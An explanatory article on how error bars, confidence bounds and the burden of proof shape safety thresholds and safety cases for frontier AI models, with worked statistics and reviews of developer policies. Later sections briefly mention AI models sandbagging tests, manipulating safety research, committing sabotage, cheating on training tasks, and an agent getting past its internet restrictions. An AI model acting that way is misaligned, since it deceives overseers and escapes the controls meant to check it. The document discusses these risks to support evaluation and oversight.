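# Error bars and the burden of proof in safety thresholds for frontier AI models

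## How a capability test becomes a deployment decision

Safety thresholds for frontier AI models are limits, set in advance, on how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them. Before releasing a new one, the developer tests whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network. If the model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as policies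 that work this way.

Test results are uncertain. A model that completes 2 of 20 hacking tasks today might complete 4 of 20 tomorrow. So somebody has to decide how sure the developer must be that a model is below the threshold, and what happens to the model when nobody can be sure. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that more research is needed on how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

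### From test to decision

A capability evaluation tests whether and how often a model can do a dangerous task or a stand-in for it. Stand-ins are common because the real task is often illegal or too hazardous to try.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. In a relative capability assessment, which takes days, the developer runs the new model on standard question sets (benchmarks) and compares its scores with those of an older model it already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes it. In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. The difference in their success rates is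 the model's uplift. Simulations come closest to the real threat, but they are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

Testers generally want the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will also try hard to get it. Drawing that performance out, with better prompts, added tools or extra training, is called elicitation, and it is often done on a version of the model that seldom refuses dangerous requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful output reflects the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

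A few senior people then use the results to make what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a go/no-go decision. If they judge the model to be below the threshold, the company releases it with existing safeguards. If they judge it to be above, the company adds stronger safeguards before release. If those safeguards aren't ready, or the testers need more time, the company delays the release.

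*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. That version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided what was sufficient. This wording permits error bars but doesn't require them. The Frontier Model Forum is no stricter in its account of bottleneck assessments, which says that results "may include" error margins or confidence intervals.

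### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, but most people care about the harm it could cause. A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm is called a risk threshold. Older industries have had these for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

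Capability is only a proxy for risk. A model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen, but it causes no deaths if the people who would misuse it can't get access or if other defences hold. A company that sets capability thresholds without considering how likely harm is can therefore set them too strictly, and can tolerate far more risk in one field, such as cyberattacks, than in another. Regulators have used an even cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use that figure only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

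Nobody can yet estimate risk well enough to base deployment decisions on it directly. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and a looser method makes that easier. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by capability. They would prefer regulators to define the acceptable risk, since the harm falls largely on people outside the company.

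Setting a capability threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator will accept an added 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one. The model can then add at most about 1 in 10,000 to each group's chance of success. The analysts estimate how capable a model would have to be to add that much, and translate that level of capability into a test score.

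A deployment decision can be wrong because the analysts set the threshold at the wrong score or because the testers mismeasured the model. An error bar around the test result covers only measurement error. If the right threshold was 5% and the regulator adopted 20%, no amount of testing will reveal the mistake.

### Sampling error and confidence bounds

Suppose a model's true success rate on some family of tasks, meaning the share it would complete over unlimited attempts, is 20%. In a test of 20 attempts, the expected number of successes is 4, but chance alone produces 2 or fewer in about 21% of such tests and 5 or more in about 37%. This scatter, called sampling error, shrinks as the number of attempts grows. In 100 attempts, the same model has only about a 0.6% chance of 10 or fewer successes.

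To get an error bar, statisticians run this reasoning backwards, from the score to the true rates that are compatible with it. Take a score of 2 out of 20 and try out candidate rates:

- If the true rate were 20%, a score of 2 or lower would turn up 21% of the time, so a rate of 20% is quite compatible with the result.
- At 25% it would turn up 9% of the time.
- At 28.3% it would turn up 5% of the time, and at higher rates less often still.

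With 5% as the cut-off, 28.3% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. The lower bound comes from asking how often a low true rate would yield 2 successes or more, and it is 1.8%. A two-sided 95% confidence interval splits the 5% between its two ends and so comes out wider, at about 1% to 32%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain confidence intervals in general along these lines, as the range of values that a test at the chosen cut-off would not single out as incompatible with the data. (The figures here are "exact" bounds, which statisticians also call Clopper–Pearson bounds. They come straight from the binomial distribution and not from a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when counts are small.)

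The 95% is a property of the method. If someone repeatedly computes upper bounds this way, in tests that meet the assumptions, the bound will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not follow that this particular model has a 95% chance of a true rate under 28.3%. Once the test is over, the bound either lies above the true rate or it doesn't, and putting a probability on that requires a prior view of which rates were plausible, which the test can't supply. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls reading the 95% as that probability the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misreadings of intervals were prevalent even among people with long experience and substantial education.

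Suppose a regulator releases a model only when the upper bound is below the threshold. Then sampling luck will let through at most 5% of the models whose true rate is at or above the threshold. The share of released models that are dangerous could still be higher than 5%. It would be 100% if every model that companies submitted were above the threshold.

The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions, namely that the attempts are independent, the tasks represent the ones that matter, and the testers drew out the model's best performance.

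### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. For example, a plaintiff in a civil case and a prosecutor in a criminal case both carry the burden, but the plaintiff usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

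Statistical tests include both error bars and a burden of proof, under other names. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. Whoever wants to overturn that claim carries the burden of proof.

A manual for radiation surveys explains this more clearly than the AI literature does. US federal agencies use it to decide whether a site with radioactive residues is clean enough to release. In Scenario A (EPA, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the limit, so it stays closed unless the survey shows otherwise. In Scenario B, the null hypothesis is that the site meets the limit, so it is released unless the survey shows contamination above the limit. The same soil samples can therefore keep a site closed under A and release it under B. The manual favours A on the grounds that releasing a contaminated site is the worse mistake.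 It allows B where the limit is effectively zero, since no survey can prove that a level is below zero.

The standard of proof is what statisticians call alpha, the accepted chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The EPA describes it as the amount of evidence the decision-maker would like to see before abandoning the null. A 95% confidence bound corresponds to an alpha of 5%.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who benefits from a poor test. Under Scenario A, a weak survey fails clean sites, so the operator has a strong reason to pay for a good one. Under Scenario B, a weak survey passes contaminated sites, so the regulator has to monitor how the operator runs it. The same is true of AI evaluations. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and the test has 20 attempts, judged at 95% confidence. If the developer must prove safety, a model with a true success rate of 10%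 passes only about 12% of the time. If the government must prove danger, a model with a true success rate of 30% escapes restriction about 77% of the time, so the developer has little reason to pay for more attempts.

The same reversal appears in field tests of genetically modified crops. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* notes that a test that starts by assuming a difference is sometimes called a "proof of safety", and that it puts the responsibility for good experiments on those who want to show that the crop is safe.

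### One threshold, three results

Let the threshold be a success rate of 20%. Three models come back from testing with 2 successes in 20 attempts, 10 in 100, and 5 in 20. What happens to them depends on the decision rule:

- **Point-estimate rule:** the model goes out if its measured rate is below the threshold. The error bar plays no part.
- **Proof-of-safety rule:** the model stays restricted unless its upper confidence bound lies below the threshold.
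- **Proof-of-danger rule:** the model goes out unless its lower confidence bound lies above the threshold.

"Restricted" here means the developer holds the model back or releases it only with stronger safeguards. All bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Result | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Point estimate | Proof of safety | Proof of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1.8% | 28.3% | release | restrict | release |
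| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% | 16.4% | release | release | release |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 10.4% | 45.6% | restrict | restrict | release |

Only the test with 100 attempts leads to the same decision under every rule. The model with 2 successes in 20 has the same measured rate of 10%, but it fails under proof of safety because its true rate could plausibly be well above 20%. The model with 5 successes in 20 looks too dangerous at a measured rate of 25%, but it passes under proof of danger because a model with a true rate of 15% would score at least that high about one time in six.

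Each rule has some following. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists confidence bounds among its tools, but its worked example uses only a point estimate. The organisation deploys the system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the limit of 0.25. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a proof-of-safety rule, in which an authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the system is certified only if a statistical upper bound on its true failure rate is below that level. People apply the proof-of-danger rule, often without noticing, when they argue that a model may be released because nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

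A cautious regulator could instead skip the error bars and lower the threshold. Koessler and colleagues favour such a safety margin, made larger for more severe and irreversible harms. This approach is easy to administer, but at a threshold of 12%, the point-estimate rule still treats 2 of 20 and 10 of 100 alike, since both are 10%, whereas a confidence bound favours the developer who ran the longer test.

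Whether a threshold needs a stated statistical confidence and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive have to be decided together. A regulator that asks for 95% confidence has to say whether it means the upper or lower bound, and that choice assigns the burden of proof. If the regulator assigns the burden without setting a confidence level, the side that has to prove its case doesn't know how strong its evidence must be.

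The confidence level also determines how much the burden of proof matters. In a test of 20 attempts at 95% confidence, only a score of 0 clears a model under proof of safety, and only a score of 8 or more restricts it under proof of danger. For scores from 1 to 7, the outcome depends entirely on which rule applies. At 50% confidence, the two rules disagree only at a score of 4. At 99%, even a score of 0 doesn't clear the model under proof of safety, because the upper bound is 20.6%, which is above the threshold. A developer who had to prove safety at that level would need more than 20 attempts, however harmless the model.

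## The case for a confidence bound that the developer must meet

A regulator or the developer can prepare for inconclusive evidence by setting out the threshold, the confidence level and a test plan in writing before testing starts. The plan covers the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Under the proof-of-safety rule, if the upper bound is above the threshold, the model stays restricted until the developer adds safeguards or brings better evidence.

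For uplift studies, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lets developers choose between this rule and the point-estimate rule. If the confidence interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends more work with a larger sample.

### What a bare score leaves out

A reported success rate of 0% could come from 10 attempts or from 1,000. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 26% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. Readers often can't tell how many attempts were made. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a blog post built around a reply from the statistician, criticizes AI companies for typically publishing single numbers without intervals, even when they test for extreme and improbable dangers.

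The companies may well have the intervals. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, commented on Gelman's blog that the company "of course" measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on bad convention, laziness and the wish to write for a worldwide audience. He also noted that an error bar depends on what one counts. Suppose a model answers 150 science questions ten times each and gets half the answers right. If all 1,500 answers are independent, the standard error (roughly, how far a measured score typically falls from the true one) is 1.3 percentage points. If the ten answers to each question always agree, there are effectively only 150 observations, and the standard error is 4.1 points. Writing the test plan in advance settles how to count before anyone knows which method makes the model look better.

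Much of the current interest in error bars for AI tests goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic. According to the Gelman post, its recommendations include sampling several answers to each question, using standard errors that remain valid under messier conditions, and asking enough questions to detect the difference that matters.

Miller's formulas use a bell-curve approximation, which suits benchmarks with many questions, but tests of dangerous capabilities often have few. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed. The exact upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%. In 2025, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advised against the bell-curve method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. A rule that only requires "error bars" would still allow that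 method on small tests, so the test plan should also say how the error bars will be calculated.

### Fixing the rule before the result

A company that interprets its own results has much to gain from reading them favourably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 developers, and all of them earned less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to big decisions such as pausing development. Under such wording, a developer could either release or restrict a model after a worrying test.

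Under its December 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) accepts a model only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK test is below 1 in 2. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. An earlier version of the policy had the same limit when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit, as written, made no exception for coding models.

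xAI's excuse may have been reasonable. Under a rule fixed in advance, though, the company would have had to write the exception for coding models before it saw the results. The published number did at least let an outsider spot the departure. It couldn't prevent one, since xAI was judging its own compliance.

The error rate also depends on the developer sticking to the testing plan. If a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, a single test will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time. If the developer can run five separate tests and submit the best result, that chance rises to as much as 23%.

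Enlarging the sample after an unclear result, as Raman and colleagues recommend, carries the same danger. A developer who keeps adding attempts, recomputes the bound each time and stops as soon as it passes will eventually clear a model right at the threshold. So the plan has to limit the number of extensions and make each check stricter to compensate.

### Rules that outsiders can check

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. A confidence bound comes close to that, because anyone with the counts and the method can redo the calculation, and an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test.

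This matters more now that some laws refer to the companies' own policies. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework, but the study of the 12 frameworks notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", but much easier if the company promised an upper bound below 5% and released a model with a bound of 7%.

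Experts prefer the idea of outside checks to rigid rules. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme. The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean agreement |
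|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
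| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

External verification got the highest score of the 98 statements in the survey. 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest such share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues attribute the split on strict rules mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates.

That last result is weaker evidence against a confidence bound than it may seem. The statement was about risk thresholds, which require an estimate of real-world harm, whereas a bound on a capability test only requires counting successes. None of the 98 statements mentioned a confidence level. However, the experts also agreed, at 1.21, that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. The survey may also overstate support for thresholds in general, since it included no direct question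 about whether they were a good idea.

### Small samples and xAI's one-in-twenty limit

Under a point-estimate rule, a developer with a dangerous model is more likely to pass if it tests less. xAI's December 2025 framework, for example, allowed deployment if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but it specified neither a number of questions nor a confidence level. The questions came from a set of harmless and restricted ones that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test measures how well the safeguards hold rather than what the model knows, but the statistics are the same.

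Suppose a system's true answer rate is 10%, twice the limit. Its chance of passing depends on how many restricted questions the testers ask and on which rule they apply:

| Questions asked | Answers allowed, point estimate | Chance of passing | Answers allowed, 95% upper bound | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 35% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 12% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 59 | 2 | 6% | 0 | 0.2% |
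| 100 | 4 | 2% | 1 | 0.03% |

With ten questions and a point estimate, this system passes about a third of the time. Under the confidence bound, even a perfect score on ten questions isn't enough to pass, so the developer has to run a larger test. This matters in practice because, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report, published findings of no danger tend to come from tests too small to support them.

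If the system answers no questions, the test needs at least 59 to put the 95% upper bound on the answer rate below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no answers to *n* independent questions would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.1% for 58 questions and 4.8% for 59. If the system answers one question, the test needs at least 93, and if it answers two, at least 124.

Even a good system, with a true answer rate of 1%, would pass the 59-question test only about 55% of the time, so a sensible developer would plan to use more questions. With 1,000 questions, the system could answer up to 38 and still pass. The questions also have to be a fair sample of what would-be attackers might ask, so 59 rewordings of one question would not be enough.

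A confidence bound would fix only part of what is wrong with xAI's limit. The same critical blog post notes that xAI did not specify whether the rate applies with or without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and the two rates could be very different. The limit may also be too high. If the true answer rate is 5%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The post concludes that meeting the limit is little evidence of safety, and testing with more questions wouldn't change that.

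xAI has since taken a different approach. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) decides whether risks are acceptable using risk tiers and a "margin of security", and the section on this decision no longer contains the 1-in-20 limit. To reach a final decision, the company weighs its evidence as a whole and considers how reliable the tests were. That lets xAI take account of a weak test. It also means that an outsider can no longer compare a result with a published limit.

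The new wording closely follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must apply their criteria for acceptable risk with a safety margin. The margin must suit the risk and account for uncertainties, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The Code does not specify a confidence level or the size of the margin, so a signatory could satisfy it by computing an upper bound, or by lowering the threshold and comparing it with a score that has no confidence bound.

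### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl want a regulator to supply the missing number. Their scheme separates a political decision from a technical one.

In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority sets and publishes the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the domain of use, ε, which is the range of input variation the system must handle. Engineers can't derive δ, because it expresses how much harm a society will tolerate. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, by which a society implicitly accepts the accidents that still happen below it.

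In the second stage, the developer computes the upper bound with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the system's inputs and outputs. The bound must be no higher than δ. After a significant update, the developer has to test again against the same δ and ε.

Levy and Perl work through the procedure for a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians:

1. The developer draws a random sample of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
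2. RoMA makes many slightly disturbed versions of each image, for instance with glare or sensor noise, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. It fits a bell curve to those values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake.
4. gRoMA averages the estimates over all images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average can stray from the true value.

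The case study takes δ from aviation's figure of one failure in a billion operating hours. It divides this failure budget among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car would meet it. A regulator could use the result as a checklist. But the case study contains no measured failure rate, so it doesn't show whether any braking system could pass. The first step also has a gap, because the sample includes only images that the network gets right. The bound therefore doesn't account for pedestrians the network misses in undisturbed images.

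To show at 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even with no failures. The exact method from the previous section requires about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could make developers retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. Confidence bounds need not be this conservative. For xAI's 5% limit at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 questions with none answered, while the exact bound requires 59. A regulator that adopts this kind of rule should choose the method as carefully as the threshold.

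The assumption that the values follow a bell curve is weaker. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, too far out for a test on a few thousand samples to check whether the curve still fits. For language models, the curve can fail to fit even for much less extreme events. When testers insert random typing errors, the values often don't follow a bell curve even after transformation, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. RoMA's estimates can still be good, and in one comparison with an exhaustive count they were off by only 0.17 percentage points. That error is small enough for a 5% limit but more than a million times too large for a limit of one in a billion. If the curve doesn't fit, the developer can ask for a certificate covering a narrower domain or count every possible case, though counting is impractical for networks with more than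 a few thousand neurons.

RoMA's most serious limit for frontier AI is that it treats failures as random accidents. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for a phrasing that works, and a system that fails very rarely on random variations of a question may fail every time on that phrasing.

So the tools themselves are a poor fit for most capability thresholds, but the two-stage structure transfers better. An authority could set a maximum success rate for a hacking test, run by skilled testers who are trying to make the model succeed, and require an exact upper confidence bound on the model's success rate to fall below that maximum. This would avoid both the bell-curve assumption and Hoeffding's margin. The authority would still have to decide which tasks and attack methods represent the real threat.

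### Approval before release

A bound that the developer *must* meet implies that somebody can block a product that doesn't meet it. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have that power. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for frontier AI, calls this arrangement approval regulation. Under it, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The law puts the burden of proof on the company, so if the experiments are inconclusive, the regulator does not approve the product and the company cannot release it.

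*Certified Safe* (2024) models its scheme mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. For aircraft, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer may sell the aircraft only after the regulator has verified the results. For AI, the process would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a high computation threshold. To get permission to train, the company would first submit a timeline, its security measures and forecasts of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would get a deployment card with the conditions under which the company may release it.

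A confidence bound would fit into that list. The regulator could require a "success rate below 5% on this family of tasks, at 95% confidence", and the company would know before the end of training how much testing it had to pay for. Requiring approval would also address the weakness in the Grok Code Fast 1 case, because the company could still argue for an exception but would have to persuade somebody else.

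*Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who had publicly backed approval regulation by 2024. It also names five obstacles. Companies might use a model internally without approval, a computation limit might cover harmless models, and the process might slow American innovation. The other two obstacles are that the regulator needs a complete and specific list of what makes a model ready for release, and reliable experiments for every item. A 95% bound does not protect against a danger missing from the list. *Certified Safe* therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to start improving evaluation methods, and policymakers to start specifying release conditions, well before any such law takes effect.

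## The case for a reasoned safety argument instead of a fixed test

A regulator that relies on a confidence bound has to pick the right test in advance and trust that it worked. Suppose a model completes none of 59 hacking tasks. The upper bound on its success rate is just under 5%, so it clears a 5% limit, even if the logs record that its tools crashed in 20 of the attempts. A bound can also hold back a harmless model. A model that completes 2 of 20 tasks fails a 20% limit, even if it does worse on every other test than a model that has been on sale for a year without causing trouble.

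Some researchers and developers would therefore leave the burden of proof on the developer but let it meet that burden by writing out its reasons for believing that the model is safe and attaching the evidence. Somebody would then judge the reasons and evidence as a whole. The crashed tools would count against the first model, and the comparison with the older model would count in favour of the second.

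### What a safety case contains

Such a document is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. The car, aviation, rail and nuclear industries all use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. So somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the developer can write a safety case, just as somebody has to set the threshold for a confidence bound.

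A safety case starts from a claim, such as "a novice cannot use this model to break into a power company's network". The developer then offers evidence, such as a hacking exercise in which novices who had the model did no better than novices who had only a search engine. The developer also needs an argument for why a result from an exercise applies to a real power company. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine this argument if correct. For example, the novices may have had an afternoon, while a real attacker has months. The developer has to answer the defeater with more evidence, make a narrower claim, or admit that the doubt remains.

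### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. Developers make this argument implicitly whenever they cite a capability evaluation as a reason to release a model. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* states the argument explicitly for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, wrote the template with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

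The main claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the template splits it into two smaller claims: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The developer then works from the claim down to the tests:

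1. It divides the risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, because a model that can't manage those very likely can't manage harder ones.
2. It chooses stand-in tasks for each risk model. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. Expert opinion or experiments with people have to show that the exercises are a fair substitute.
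3. It decides how to run each task: automatically, automatically with human oversight, or as an uplift study with human participants. It also explains why the test is good enough, with evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model wasn't sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

Writing the argument out lets a critic say exactly where it fails. A critic of a cyber case might raise doubts like these:

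| Step in the argument | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The easiest attacks stand for all attacks | The model fails at some attacks that people find easy but succeeds at others that they find hard |
| The exercises stand for real attacks | Real networks have weaknesses that none of the exercises include |
| The results show the model's true ability | The testers used poor prompts, or the model was sandbagging |
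| The score is below the threshold | There were too few attempts, or the threshold is too high |

A confidence bound accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of attempts. Other sources of uncertainty have to be assessed by judgement, and a developer that reports only a bound never has to discuss them.

The institute presents the template as a proof of concept that covers only part of a safety case. A full case would also need arguments that, for example, the company has a good safety culture and well-trained staff.

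It also warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests reflect real dangerous ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. If a model completes 1% of the tasks and the threshold is 20%, the testers would have to be badly wrong for the model to be dangerous. If it completes 15%, a modest error would be enough. Under a fixed test, a model with an upper bound of 19% passes just as one with an upper bound of 2% does.

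Near the threshold, then, the developer needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards would prevent misuse. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of argument for a model that could cause harm. In a control argument, the developer argues that something stops the model from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, it argues that the model can be trusted not to. Even these arguments usually depend on the model being unable to do something. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

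The warning calls for developers to be more careful when a result is close to a threshold, but it doesn't define "close". The template leaves the thresholds to other work, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in a case and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Anthropic's "strong argument" standard

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes a reasoned safety argument the standard for the most dangerous capabilities. At each capability threshold, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that a certain kind of harm won't follow.

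One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model has to argue that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument also has to cover well-resourced teams of experts if the model reaches the threshold for novel weapons.

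Another threshold covers models in a position to commit serious sabotage, for example inside an AI company. At first, the developer can argue for safety mainly from the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people. The AI Security Institute describes the same shift away from arguments based on inability.

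The evidence has to be strongest for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. By the time such models exist, AI systems might have done much of the research behind the safety case and might have manipulated it, so Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards".

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. In 2024, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now also considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid."

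The "should" in the standard is important. The wording comes from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Two exceptions apply to models that could greatly accelerate research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it has a strong argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
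- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will delay until it has matched their overall reduction of risk.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Under the industry-wide recommendation, an inconclusive argument counts against the developer, but Anthropic's own commitments let it go ahead in most situations as long as it explains why.

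Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next three months. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over outside review. Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes that Anthropic lists specifies what standard a strong argument must meet.

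### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training

OpenAI wants safety cases to start earlier, while a model is still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The paper came out soon after OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent got past its internet restrictions.

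Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. Under these, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on training tasks. They should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models train, to find gaps before a model does. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it leads to harm, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set specific thresholds that block progress. A safety case based on these guidelines would therefore contain some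 fixed tests. The guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

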